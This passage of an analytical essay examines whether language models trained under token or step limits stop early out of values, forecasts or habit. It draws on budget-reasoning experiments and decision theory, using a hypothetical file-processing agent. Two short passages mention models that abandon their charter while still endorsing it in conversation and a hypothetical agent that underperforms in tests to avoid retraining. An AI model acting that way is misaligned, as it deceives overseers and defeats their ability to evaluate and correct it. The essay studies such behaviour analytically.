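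*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) examines whether such differences come from the token limit in training or the one in testing. In its experiment, models trained on maths under various limits and were then tested both at their own limit and at 4,096 tokens. In both tests, models trained under higher limits did better on problems unlike those in training, and the others didn't catch up when allowed more tokens.

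Training under a token ceiling doesn't always make answers short. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, trained models under a 3,072-token ceiling with several methods. Answers got shorter at first under all of them, but with some methods they later grew slightly longer again. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the length of a Llama model's answers varied widely and then stuck at the 4,096-token ceiling after about 200 steps. Training had broken down in that case. An agent that planned around the ceiling would avoid reaching it, whether it valued the limit or only predicted it, because an answer that reaches the ceiling usually gets no reward.

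### Budgets requested in words

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Process*, separated the ceiling from the budget described in the prompt. They trained three copies of Qwen3-8B on hard maths problems. Each problem came with one of four instructions that stood for budgets of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens without containing a number. The most urgent was "Now time is urgent, please give me an answer immediately".

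Two of the copies earned a point for any correct answer, one with a limit of 8,000 tokens and the other with a limit of 16,000. The third also had a limit of 8,000, but earned the point only if its correct answer fitted the budget. In the test, all three could write up to 32,768 tokens.

| Training | Correct, 1,000-token budget | Correct and within 1,000 tokens | Average length, 1,000-token budget | Average length, 8,000-token budget |
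|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.407 | 0.000 | 7,554 | 8,977 |
| Correctness, ceiling 16,000 | 0.782 | 0.037 | 5,120 | 5,599 |
| Correctness, ceiling 8,000 | 0.786 | 0.284 | 1,892 | 2,413 |
| Correctness within budget, ceiling 8,000 | 0.765 | 0.733 | 472 | 1,124 |

For the third copy, the paper also gives slightly different average lengths, 421 and 1,409 tokens.

The first two copies differed only in their ceilings, yet the one with the higher ceiling wrote more than twice as much and was only about as accurate under every instruction. This is hard to explain as planning, because an answer of 2,000 tokens fits easily under either ceiling. A model that valued or predicted a limit of 16,000 had no more reason to write 5,000 tokens than one with a limit of 8,000. Habit is a better explanation. The original model's answers averaged between 6,400 and 9,000 tokens, so a ceiling of 8,000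 would have cut off many more of them than one of 16,000, and put more pressure on the model to change its style.

The equal accuracy also makes this a weak test of what happens when a limit is raised, like a file run in which there is no tool to build. If longer answers are no better, a forecast-limited agent that knew about the extra 24,000 tokens would also leave them unused.

The results do show that the model does not always stop at its old ceiling. The test included 254 problems with the 8,000-token budget. The copy trained under the 8,000-token ceiling solved 81.1% of them overall and 79.5% within 8,000 tokens. About four of its correct answers were therefore longer than 8,000 tokens, the most it could have used in training.

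The urgent wording had little effect on the first two copies. This doesn't show that they predicted the limit poorly, because the real limit in their training was the same whatever the instruction said. The third copy adjusted its length, so it can't have learned one fixed stopping point. It might value only correct answers within the current budget, expect a late answer to be worthless, or have learned a separate routine for each of the four sentences. Its training also mostly penalized long answers rather than cutting them off, since answers could run past the three smaller budgets.

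Some newer models train under a varying limit that they can see. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that receives an effort setting. In training, this setting controls how many tokens the model may use, and a penalty grows with length. Reinforcement learning extended the range of settings over which extra computation improved the model's results. The model can make good use of a larger allowance when told about it. A forecast-limited agent would do this, but so would a model that cares about doing well within whatever budget it has.

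### Three problems in one budget

In *Engagement Process* and the truncation experiments, each problem had its own token limit. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead had the model solve three maths problems in a single response, with a shared budget of, for example, 5,120 tokens. The reward depended on how many answers were correct and whether they were in the right format. Length didn't affect the reward directly, but a model that spent 4,000 tokens on the first problem had little left for the other two.

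The team then gave the trained models one problem at a time and up to 32,768 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model used between 39.8% and 62.6% fewer tokens than before on five sets of problems. Its accuracy rose on three sets and fell on two. On AIME 2025 it fell from 40.0% to 33.3%, a difference of only two problems out of 30. A 4-billion-parameter model used 15.8% to 31.8% fewer tokens and became more accurate on all five sets.

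Yang and colleagues attribute this to "an intrinsic awareness of resource pressure". But there is no such pressure with a single problem. If the model had been saving tokens for the next problem, it should have stopped when there was no next problem. The result therefore rules out a model that saves tokens only when it notices that problems compete for them. The remaining explanations are a habit of writing tersely, an expectation that the whole response will end at around 5,000 tokens, and a goal that covers only that much text.

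When given several problems at once, the smaller model used fewer tokens per problem as the number of problems rose. The earlier model it was trained from did the same, though it had never shared a budget across problems. The length of the whole response is more informative. Across three test sets and one to five problems, the average total (tokens per problem times the number of problems) ranges from about 2,500 to 5,100 for the smaller model and from about 5,400 to 22,900 for the earlier one.

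The trained model's responses stayed, on average, just within the example budget of 5,120 tokens, even with five problems and more than six times as much room. A habit of writing each solution tersely doesn't fully explain this, since five terse solutions should take about five times as long as one. On AMC 2023, another competition set, the response to five problems was less than twice as long as the response to one, and accuracy fell from 87.5% to 50.0%. The model seems to have learned something about the length of a whole response. A routine of shortening the work as the text gets longer would have this effect, and so would a prediction of the halt or a goal that ends there. The comparison is rough because the earlier model's averages include some answers that degenerated into thousands of tokens of repetition.

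The larger model behaved very differently. It solved 83.3% of the AIME 2025 problems, averaging 17,498 tokens each, down from 20,773 before training. If it was trained under the same 5,120-token budget, it went far past that limit as soon as the limit was raised, and did so competently. That would rule out a stop-seeking agent and show that skills for working past a limit can survive training that never uses them. A forecast-limited agent might continue like this after finding that no halt had come. But the model had learned to write long answers before this training began, so it may just have kept an old habit.

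### Stopping near the training length

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Cache* that training under a token limit teaches models to stop early. As a result, models rarely write past that limit even when they could. When they do, their reasoning often becomes repetitive because the text they are continuing is longer than any they saw in training.

The evidence for the first part is partly circular. The main model Wu and colleagues studied, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, can read up to 262,144 tokens, but its developers haven't published the limit it was trained under. Wu and colleagues estimate that limit at about 16,000 tokens because 99.17% of the model's answers to a set of competition problems finished within that length. The same figure can't also be evidence that the model stays within its limit. They trained another copy under a known limit of 32,000 tokens, and 99.17% of its answers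 finished in time when tested at that same limit. This shows that the copy had learned to finish within its limit, but not what it would do if the limit were raised.

Their main experiment is more informative about why models stop. They had the model write up to 16,000 tokens, summarise its work in a paragraph or two, and start again from the problem and the summary. Over 12 rounds, accuracy on the competition problems rose from 39.8% to 56.7% without any further training. After training on this procedure, accuracy reached 66.3%. The model used about as many tokens in later rounds as in earlier ones.

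So the model still had useful things to try when it stopped. But all three kinds of agent could continue in this way. A model that cares only about the answer in its current response gets a new response in each round. A forecast-limited agent would expect each round to end at the usual point and do its best within it. A habitual agent would face a task of familiar length in each of the 12 rounds. The experiment never asks for a text longer than the model is used to, so it can't show how the model regards the limit itself.

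### A habit trained on purpose

The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* by Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) suggests that a lack of longer texts in training isn't enough to make a model stop early. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate worked examples of at most 16,000 tokens, but on a set of programming problems it still reached its maximum of 40,960 tokens 60% of the time. Unlike reinforcement learning with a token ceiling, this training did not penalize the model for running too long.

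To fix this, the team took long pieces of the model's own reasoning and inserted the marker that ends reasoning at exactly 30,000 tokens. They then trained the model to produce the marker at that point, without training it on the reasoning before it. They call what it learned "a counting behavior". The share of programming answers that ran to the maximum fell from 60.0% to 0.1%, and the score rose from 28.6 to 42.5 because many more answers reached a conclusion.

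This is the clearest case of a habitual agent among these experiments. The second stage of training didn't reward the model for finishing or halt it for running over, so nothing in that stage would teach it to value or expect a limit. The training only made one token much more likely at one position. Someone who saw only the finished model would see it stop reasoning at 30,000 tokens with 10,000 still available, much as a stop-seeking agent would.

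Li and colleagues found a similar persistence in a much simpler program after a limit was added. The program chose between five ways of thinking about a task, with the slower ones more accurate, and stored the learned value of each choice in a table. A version trained where thinking took no time chose the slowest way in 93.6% of tests. When thinking did take time, this version missed the deadline in 79.0% of tests. A version trained where thinking took time chose the slowest way in only 21.2% of tests and never missed a deadline. The first version had no separate forecast to correct when the time rules changed.

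## Whether behaviour could show which kind of agent it is

A model that keeps its answers short under a higher token limit may do so because of what it values, what it expects or what it is used to. Economists and philosophers faced a similar problem decades ago, when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets.

### Beliefs and values in one product

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines someone trying to predict a foreign election by watching how a local expert bets. The expert believes one candidate will win, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no payment would matter to her afterwards. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and the observer wrongly concludes that she expects him to lose.

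The mistake is possible because expected utility multiplies beliefs by values. If a bet pays x(s) in state s, where a state is one way the world might turn out, its value to the agent is:

$$V = \sum_s p(s)\,u\big(s, x(s)\big)$$

If you double the utilities in one state, halve its probability and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, the agent's choices stay the same. Choices therefore reveal only the products of probability and utility, and an observer can separate the two only by assuming something about one of them. Observers usually assume that a payment is worth the same in every state. This is false for the expert, whose utility depends on the state.

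Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) used a currency example to show that the assumption can be ambiguous even when nothing looks odd. In a version with two states, a dollar buys 100 yen in state A and 150 yen in state B, and an agent is indifferent between receiving a dollar in A and a dollar in B. If dollars are worth the same to the agent in both states, it considers A and B equally likely. But the agent must also be indifferent between 100 yen in A and 150 yen in B. If yen are worth the same to it in both states, it assigns A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, and both accounts predict the same bets.

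Leonard Savage's theorem is the best-known method for deriving probabilities from choices. In it, an event is null for an agent if the agent never cares what it would receive in that event, and every null event gets a probability of zero. Baccelli gives the example of Mr Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Smith thinks the two results equally likely, but if she died, nothing would matter to him any more. He doesn't care what sum he would receive in that case, so Savage's method assigns her death a probability of zero. Baccelli calls an event "cognitively null" if the agent thinks it won't happen, and "conatively null" if nothing the agent could receive in it would matter to the agent.

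For the file-processing agent, the event in question is that the run continues past step 10. Let p be the probability the agent gives to a run of 20 steps instead of 10, and w the weight its goal gives to a file finished after step 10, compared with one finished earlier. Building the tool at the start costs two files before step 10 and gains ten afterwards, so the agent builds it if:

$$10\,p\,w > 2, \quad\text{that is, } p\,w > 0.2$$

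The product is zero for both agents: p is zero for the forecast-limited agent because it expects that the later steps will not happen, and w is zero for the goal-limited agent because those steps would not matter to it.

Some decision theorists are content to know only the product, since that is enough to predict many choices, including this agent's while the limit stays in place. But once designers raise p by extending the run, an observer who knows only that the product used to be zero can't predict what the agent will do.

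### Changing the probability

The economist Drèze describes two ways to separate an agent's probabilities from its utilities. One uses actions that change how likely a state is, and the other uses new information. In his example, a sailor crossing from Bermuda to the Azores may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or a storm that breaks the mast. Taking on a volunteer crew makes a broken mast less likely relative to minor damage, but can't change the chance of a storm. Waiting for tomorrow's weather report lets the sailor revise how likely he thinks a storm is. An observer who sees his preferences with and without each option can compare his utilities across all three states.

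In general, the observer needs as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states, and the sailor's utilities must not depend on which action he took. Drèze notes that Karni's later models relax this restriction and let the sailor judge for himself how likely each report is. Drèze still thinks the conditions will fail in many situations, perhaps most.

Neither route is available during training under an enforced limit, because no action affects the halt and the agent is never told that the halt might not come. After training, designers could announce that a random draw will extend the run to 20 steps with a stated probability. An agent that starts building the tool once this probability passes 0.2 gives later files full weight. One that waits until the probability passes 0.4 gives them half weight, and one that never builds, even when the extension is certain, gives them a weight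 of 0.2 at most.

These figures assume that the agent believes the announcement. An agent that cares fully about later files but halves any probability it is told also starts building at 0.4, like the trusting agent that gives later files half weight. The behaviour depends on the product of trust and value, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

Designers could measure trust using a choice whose reward arrives within ten steps. For example, opening a box might take one step and yield four finished files with an announced probability. An agent that trusts the announcement opens the box when that probability is above 0.25, while an agent that halves the announced probability opens it only above 0.5. But an agent might trust announcements about boxes and still doubt one about the halt, after thousands of episodes that confirmed the halt.

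Bets settled by step 10 can also reveal the agent's forecast. Suppose the designers have already decided how long a run will be, and they offer the agent a choice between one extra file if the run will halt at step 10 and nine if it will continue. An agent that thinks the chance of continuing is above 10% should choose the nine. This includes a goal-limited agent, which wants the extra files whether or not the run continues. If an agent's bets show that it expects to continue and it still doesn't build the tool, it probably gives later files little weight. If it bets on the halt, its goal remains unknown, because either kind of agent can predict the halt.

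Another method, due to Karni and Schmeidler, does not depend on the agent's forecast. They would ask Mr Smith to compare imagined outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has failed" and "$0 and the operation has failed", or lotteries over such outcomes with stated probabilities. If he is indifferent between all the outcomes in which the operation has failed, its failure is conatively null. That still doesn't reveal how likely he thinks failure is. Baccelli points out that nobody can offer Mr Smith these options, so his answers express preferences that go beyond any choice he could make. Baccelli argues that every complete solution to the problem has to go beyond choices.

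Researchers can easily ask a language model such questions, for instance whether a file finished at step 11 is worth anything, but its answers may not describe the goal it acts on. In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, models that had mostly stopped following their charter still endorsed it in conversation about as often as before.

A test can also give the agent a reason to behave differently. In Drèze's example, an archer gets money for missing a target. He will gladly bet on a miss because he can miss on purpose, so we can learn little about his skill from his bets. Similarly, a training-gaming agent with an unlimited goal might do plain work in a test to avoid retraining.

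### A reward and a planner

These tests assume that the agent does what it expects will best serve its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without that assumption. They treat a policy as the output of a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains the agent's biases, limited foresight and false beliefs, so it would also contain a forecast of the halt.

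Even if the observer knows the policy perfectly, any reward function is compatible with it, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring human preferences, where this ambiguity is a problem for an AI that tries to serve a person. Whatever the AI does, the person might have a reward function under which its choices are at least half as bad as the worst possible.

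A preference for simple explanations might seem to help, but they argue that it doesn't. Three strange explanations are always available, and each has a counterpart in the file example:

- The planner ignores the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. This resembles the habitual agent.
- The planner looks only at the current step, and the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does there. This resembles the agent that cares only about spending the current step on a file.
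- The planner picks the action with the lowest reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the policy does. This agent hates processing files and is perfectly bad at avoiding it.

Each of these pairs takes only a few more instructions to write down than the policy itself. No pair of planner and reward can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. These strange pairs are therefore among the simplest, at least in any programming language that can express the extra instructions briefly. Reversing both the planner and the reward also turns any sensible explanation into an opposite one of about the same complexity.

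Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the explanations people find reasonable for human behaviour are more complex than the strange ones, because human biases are full of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their argument applies less well to the file agent, whose sensible explanations are short.

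They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Behaviour alone can't supply these assumptions. People often agree about each other's aims, so they must already share some of them.

An observer who assumes that the file agent isn't trying to fail can rule out the agent that hates files, but not the goal-limited or the forecast-limited agent, since both plan sensibly toward a sensible goal. To tell those two apart, the observer would have to assume what the agent expects or what it values after step 10, which is what the observer wanted to find out.

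The goal-limited and forecast-limited agents behave differently once a believable announcement extends the run, so observing an agent in more environments can help tell which of the two it is. This requires first assuming that the agent plans reasonably well. New environments cannot reveal an agent that hates files and always plans badly, because it behaves like its sensible twin in every environment.

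In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used an assumption of this kind to infer people's beliefs and then their goals. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The researchers assumed that each player acted nearly optimally given what that player believed about the controls. They estimated these beliefs from tasks with known goals, and could then use the estimates to infer where a player was trying to go. The estimated beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did.

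With only one training task, the method can attribute to the player the absurd belief that every action leads straight to the target. Several tasks with different goals rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain the actions in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that a player's beliefs are close to the truth. For an agent trained in ten-step runs, this would mean assuming that it predicts the halt accurately, while leaving its goal open. They found that learning the correct beliefs is usually too difficult in practice when the goals are also unknown. An observer of the file agent would do best to begin with bets whose rewards arrive by step 10, because every candidate goal values the same thing within that period.

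### What one environment rules out in another

Observers who can rule out some of an agent's choices may not need to know its beliefs exactly. Bellot and colleagues prove when observers can rule out choices for an AI that has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the training environment. They apply the result to the medical AI described earlier, which must choose treatment A or B for patients after a second drug has fixed their blood pressure.

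In training, 40% of patients already had that blood pressure. Treatment B worked for all of them and treatment A for half. The training data don't show how either treatment would work for the other 60% once the drug had changed their blood pressure. The AI might therefore believe that B would work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and A for anywhere from 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so an observer can't rule out either choice.

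When the outcome is simply success or failure and the AI has no other information about the patient, Theorem 1 says that an observer can rule out A in favour of B if and only if:

$$P_B(z, \text{success}) + P_A(z, \text{failure}) > 1$$

Here z is the condition that the new environment imposes, and the probabilities come from training. In the example, the sum is only 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If more than two thirds of the training patients had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the sum would exceed 1, and the worst case for B would be better than the best case for A.

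With an enforced limit, z is the condition that the run continues past step 10. As the share of training runs that meet this condition falls to zero, both terms fall to zero, and the theorem rules out nothing. Observing the agent for longer under the same limit can't change this.

Observing the AI in several environments tightens the bounds (Theorem 2), as long as its beliefs are correct in each. But if the AI learns that something has changed and neither it nor the observer knows how, the observer can't rule out any choice, whatever the AI did before (Theorem 3). So telling the file agent that "the rules about your budget have changed" would be a poor test. Telling it that the run will last 20 steps would be better, because that specifies the new environment.

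Most of these results assume that the observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI with its own notion of a patient's health, which agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases that the measure counts as successes. In the earlier worst case, the AI thought B's success rate was 40 percentage points below A's. Now it could think B is 64 points worse by its own standard. In the file example, the score agrees perfectly with both the limited and the unlimited goal throughout training, but this agreement doesn't distinguish the two goals because it covers no file finished after the halt.

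### Whether there is a fact to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals are definite enough for an observer to find. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness indicates how well a formal model fits a system, rather than an objective property of the system.

One of their reasons is that any goal can be made more specific by adding a condition. They ask how to tell someone who wants to win a tennis match from someone who wants to win it within a certain number of minutes. The goals "every file" and "every file by step 10" differ in the same way. Another reason is that behaviour gives no evidence about a goal the agent can't affect. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse that wanders at random does as well at getting cheese as a mouse that wants it. Under an enforced limit, the eleventh file is like the missing cheese, because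 no policy can get it.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can read goals from a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that goals aren't directly encoded, since very different weights can serve the same goal.

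The experiment is weak evidence about agents because its networks sorted data points and had nothing to plan or predict. The classifiers used only raw weights, whereas the earlier study that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise used activations, the values a network computes as it processes an input. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their choice of classifiers might explain the failure. Even if weights can't be read this way, a researcher could learn a lot by running the network on new inputs.

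Their evidence from biology is more relevant. They cite a study of mice which found that brain activity tracked progress through a task without representing a particular goal. A file agent might likewise represent that it is 60% of the way through a run. If its actions depended only on that, there might be no answer to whether the limit was in its goal or its forecast.

But even if the sceptical argument is right, the two kinds of agent still differ. However we describe them, only the forecast-limited agent would build the tool after a believable extension. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves recommend watching agents in realistic simulations, and simulations with different limits would reveal this difference.

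A sceptic could refine the goals again. An agent that cares about files finished within whatever budget it has would also build the tool. A chance to start a process that outlasts the halt would distinguish this agent from a forecast-limited one that values finished files no matter who finishes them, but the sceptic could then propose another goal. Each refinement that predicts different behaviour in some environment can be tested there, at least in principle. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every possible environment, no behavioural test can decide between them.

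The agents might still differ internally. If researchers found where a network represents the time remaining and changed the value from 10 to 20, a forecast-limited agent should start building the tool, while an agent whose goal ends at step 10 should not. The budget-relative agent might also build it if its goal refers to the same representation, so this test works best alongside others. Internal differences can also affect later behaviour. In the toy network with two weights, two agents were equally likely to build the tool before they received the same update, but not afterwards.

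Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, offer a more exact way to state the disagreement. They borrow a distinction from linguistics, where two sentences can differ in form but mean the same thing. The syntax of a goal is how the agent represents it, for example as a reward function. Its semantics is the preference between policies that the representation expresses. The goals of eating out less and cooking at home more differ in form but have similar meanings, although the second may be easier to plan with.

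This scheme excludes habits, because a goal has to combine with new knowledge to change behaviour. Abel and Ho describe a standard test in which experimenters move the water in a maze. If a rat with little training stops running to the old place, this counts as evidence that it has a goal. Designers could run a similar test by telling the file agent that the files in front of it no longer need processing. A habitual agent would keep processing them, while both the goal-limited and the forecast-limited agent would stop.

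In ten-step runs, the goals "every file" and "every file by step 10" rank all policies in the same order, so in Abel and Ho's terms they have the same meaning there and differ only in form. If some runs last 20 steps, the rankings and therefore the meanings differ. How far the sceptic is right therefore depends on which environments we include. Someone who will only ever use the agent in ten-step runs may have nothing more to learn about its goal, but a developer who plans to raise the limit has to include the longer runs.

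The same approach applies to world models. Abel and Ho point out that a driver can leave bike paths out of a mental map because bike paths don't affect the best route. A goal-limited agent can likewise leave the halt out of its world model, but a forecast-limited agent can't, because the halt affects which plan is best for it.
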